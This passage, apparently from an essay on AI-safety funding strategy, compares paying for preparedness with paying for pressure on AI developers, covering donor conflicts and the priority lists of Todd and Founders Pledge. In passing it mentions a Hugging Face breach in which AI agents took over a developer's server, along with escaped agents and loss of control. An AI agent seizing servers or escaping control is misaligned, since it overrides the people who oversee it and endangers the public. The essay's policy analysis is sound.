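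There are good reasons to think developers' money can fund pressure on developers. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards, and *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave a further $1 million of his own to a similar cause. Few independent donors have spent as much on AI legislation. The OpenAI Foundation has even more direct influence because it appoints OpenAI's board. If it wanted the company to stop testing after a serious alarm, it could appoint directors who would insist on that, which no outside campaigner can do.

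A developer can also give money without controlling how it is used. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up and a nonprofit administers. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and says it has no influence over which projects get funded.

These objections show that developers' money can pay for some kinds of pressure, mainly laws that would bind the whole industry and safety research that doesn't embarrass any particular company. They don't show that it will pay for scrutiny of the donor. When Anthropic explained a later gift to Public First Action, it stressed tighter controls on chip exports and action against rivals who copy American models, both of which would mainly burden its Chinese competitors. The same money is unlikely to have paid anyone to expose the bill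 that Anthropic was quietly showing to Congress. The OpenAI Foundation does have power over the board, but it already had that power when the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach took place. An arrangement like the one with the British fund would be harder for a watchdog to maintain, because a company that disliked the results could decline to give again.

So the inference holds best for criticism of particular companies, where independent donors do have an advantage. But such donors are rarer than they seem. Coefficient Giving's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to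 Anthropic's president. None of this proves that these people would protect the company, and all of them have funded work on the dangers of AI for years. A group that investigates Anthropic would still be wise to have at least one large funder with no such connection.

Funders that are independent of AI developers don't necessarily press them to be more careful either. The Hewlett Foundation has no evident stake in any AI developer's success, yet most of its new programme is preparedness work, and it promises "constructive engagement" with technology companies.

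Some preparedness work also needs independent money. OpenAI can sensibly pay for better air filters, because its share price doesn't depend on whether the filters work. But OpenAI is a poor choice to fund an unannounced test of how quickly it can shut down its own models, since a bad result would embarrass it. The foundation could look for preparedness projects whose results might embarrass developers before concluding that developers will fund all preparedness work.

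### Two published ways of choosing

Todd chooses among measures by asking which would help, or at least do no harm, on many different views about AI. He then looks for those that are most neglected relative to the good they could do. This produces a list of 11 priorities, which cover both strategies and a good deal else:

| Kind of work | Todd's priorities |
|---|---|
| Mostly preparedness | Protect people from engineered pandemics |
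| Mostly pressure, or work inside companies | Test models independently and track computing power; make models harder to steal |
| Both | Agree on red lines and emergency responses; plan a slowdown; keep power from concentrating |
| Neither, or support for everything | Speed up alignment research; prepare for problems after AI surpasses people; prepare to use AI itself for this work; inform and train more people; improve the list |

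The method suits a funder who is unsure whose predictions to trust. Air filters, for example, do well because they also prevent ordinary colds. But the method is somewhat biased towards preparedness, because a company will oppose any demand made on it. A safeguard that OpenAI resisted might prevent far more harm than a filter that everybody liked. Todd largely avoids this bias by consulting the people he most respects rather than looking for universal agreement, and his list includes compulsory reporting, which companies may well dislike.

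Todd's judgements about neglect can also go out of date quickly. He calls pandemic protection "unusually tractable" and says much of the work remains neglected. Soon afterwards, the OpenAI Foundation chose early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as biosecurity priorities. If its grants are large, the next $10 million for air filters will do less than Todd expected. A funder should ask each applicant whether the OpenAI Foundation has turned it down, is considering it, or has never heard of it.

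Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give to charity, takes the more usual approach of recommending organisations. Its 2024 report, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, names four priorities and one group for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for global resilience, the Institute for Law and AI for better government, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination among the major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research. Under resilience, it suggests plans for when an AI system becomes unacceptably dangerous, and ways to shut such systems down.

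The Founders Pledge report says companies are racing without enough caution, which is the usual argument for pressure, but none of the four groups it recommends mainly campaigns against careless companies. Founders Pledge may have thought governments would be better placed to restrain them. It also chose the groups before the incidents, leaks and pledges of 2026 gave campaigners so much material.

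One reader disputed the diagnosis in a comment on a forum copy of the Founders Pledge announcement, arguing that a company that understands the danger has no incentive to risk human extinction, because it would destroy itself too. In the reader's view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do, and the remedy is research rather than penalties.

Pressure does little good if developers are careless only through ignorance, but they also have incentives to take risks. An executive would die in an extinction, but that would be only one of about eight billion deaths, and the executive would keep a large share of the profits if all went well. In a pandemic that killed 50 million people, most executives would probably survive. Ignorance certainly played a part in the Hugging Face breach, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests so soon after agents had taken over one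 of its own servers.

### What is scarce, and what can go wrong?

In some areas, the main shortage is people rather than money. Todd identifies the shortage of people in government with a technical understanding of AI as especially pressing. Preparedness also needs people who can get hospitals, power companies and agencies to agree on a plan, and a bigger grant does not produce them quickly. Pressing developers to be more careful depends on insiders who are willing to speak, investigators who can understand what they hear, and contacts in both political parties. Independent funding is also scarce.

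An official with ten posts to fill could partly avoid choosing between the two strategies by hiring people who can read an AI agent's logs. They could help trace an escaped agent during an emergency and inspect developers' tests the rest of the year. They are expensive, and the official would be competing for them with the companies they would inspect. Still, five of them might do more good than ten specialists who could do only one of the two jobs.

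Some measures in each strategy produce results much sooner than others. Agreeing on a list of emergency contacts takes weeks, and organizing a useful drill takes a few months. Replacing hospital equipment takes a year or more, and improving the air in most public buildings would take many years. Publicity can sway a company within weeks, as it did with Anthropic's draft bill, while a law can take years. A funder who expects a crisis soon should therefore compare only the fast parts of each strategy, such as drills and help for employees who speak out.

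When preparedness fails, it usually only wastes money, though emergency powers are a serious exception because a government can abuse them. A failed pressure campaign more often makes things worse. It can help reckless rivals, make a safety law a partisan issue, or end an employee's career. Todd warns that every measure on his list could do more harm than good, and that anyone who is confident otherwise is wrong. A funder can limit the danger by paying for pressure campaigns in stages, for example with $3 million now and the rest after a year if the group's accusations have been accurate and it has kept allies in both parties.

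### Which conditions favour which strategy?

Most funders will meet some conditions that favor each strategy. For instance, someone who fears loss of control but owns shares in a developer could deal with the conflict of interest by selling the shares or giving to a fund that other people run.

| Condition | Strategy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis is likely within a year | Pressure through staff and the press, plus drills and contact lists | New laws, buildings and equipment would come too late |
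| Five years or more remain | Preparedness, plus pressure for laws | Slow projects have time to finish, and laws bind every developer in their territory |
| The main fear is a pandemic or cyberattack | Preparedness | Responders can contain many attacks, and open-weight developers are hard to press |
| The main fear is loss of control | Pressure, plus plans for the first hours after an escape | Few responses would work once a capable system had spread |
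| The main fear is a seizure of power | Pressure, plus legal limits on emergency powers | Finding secret loyalties requires access to developers' models |
| The donor has a stake in a developer | Preparedness, with outsiders choosing the projects | The donor would lose money if criticism succeeded |
| The donor has no such stake | Pressure, or independent tests of developers' response plans | Few others can pay for this credibly |
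| The available staff know hospitals, public health or computer security | Preparedness | They can improve defences without a developer's consent |
| The available staff are investigators, employment lawyers or former AI company employees | Pressure | They can find broken promises and protect the people who report them |
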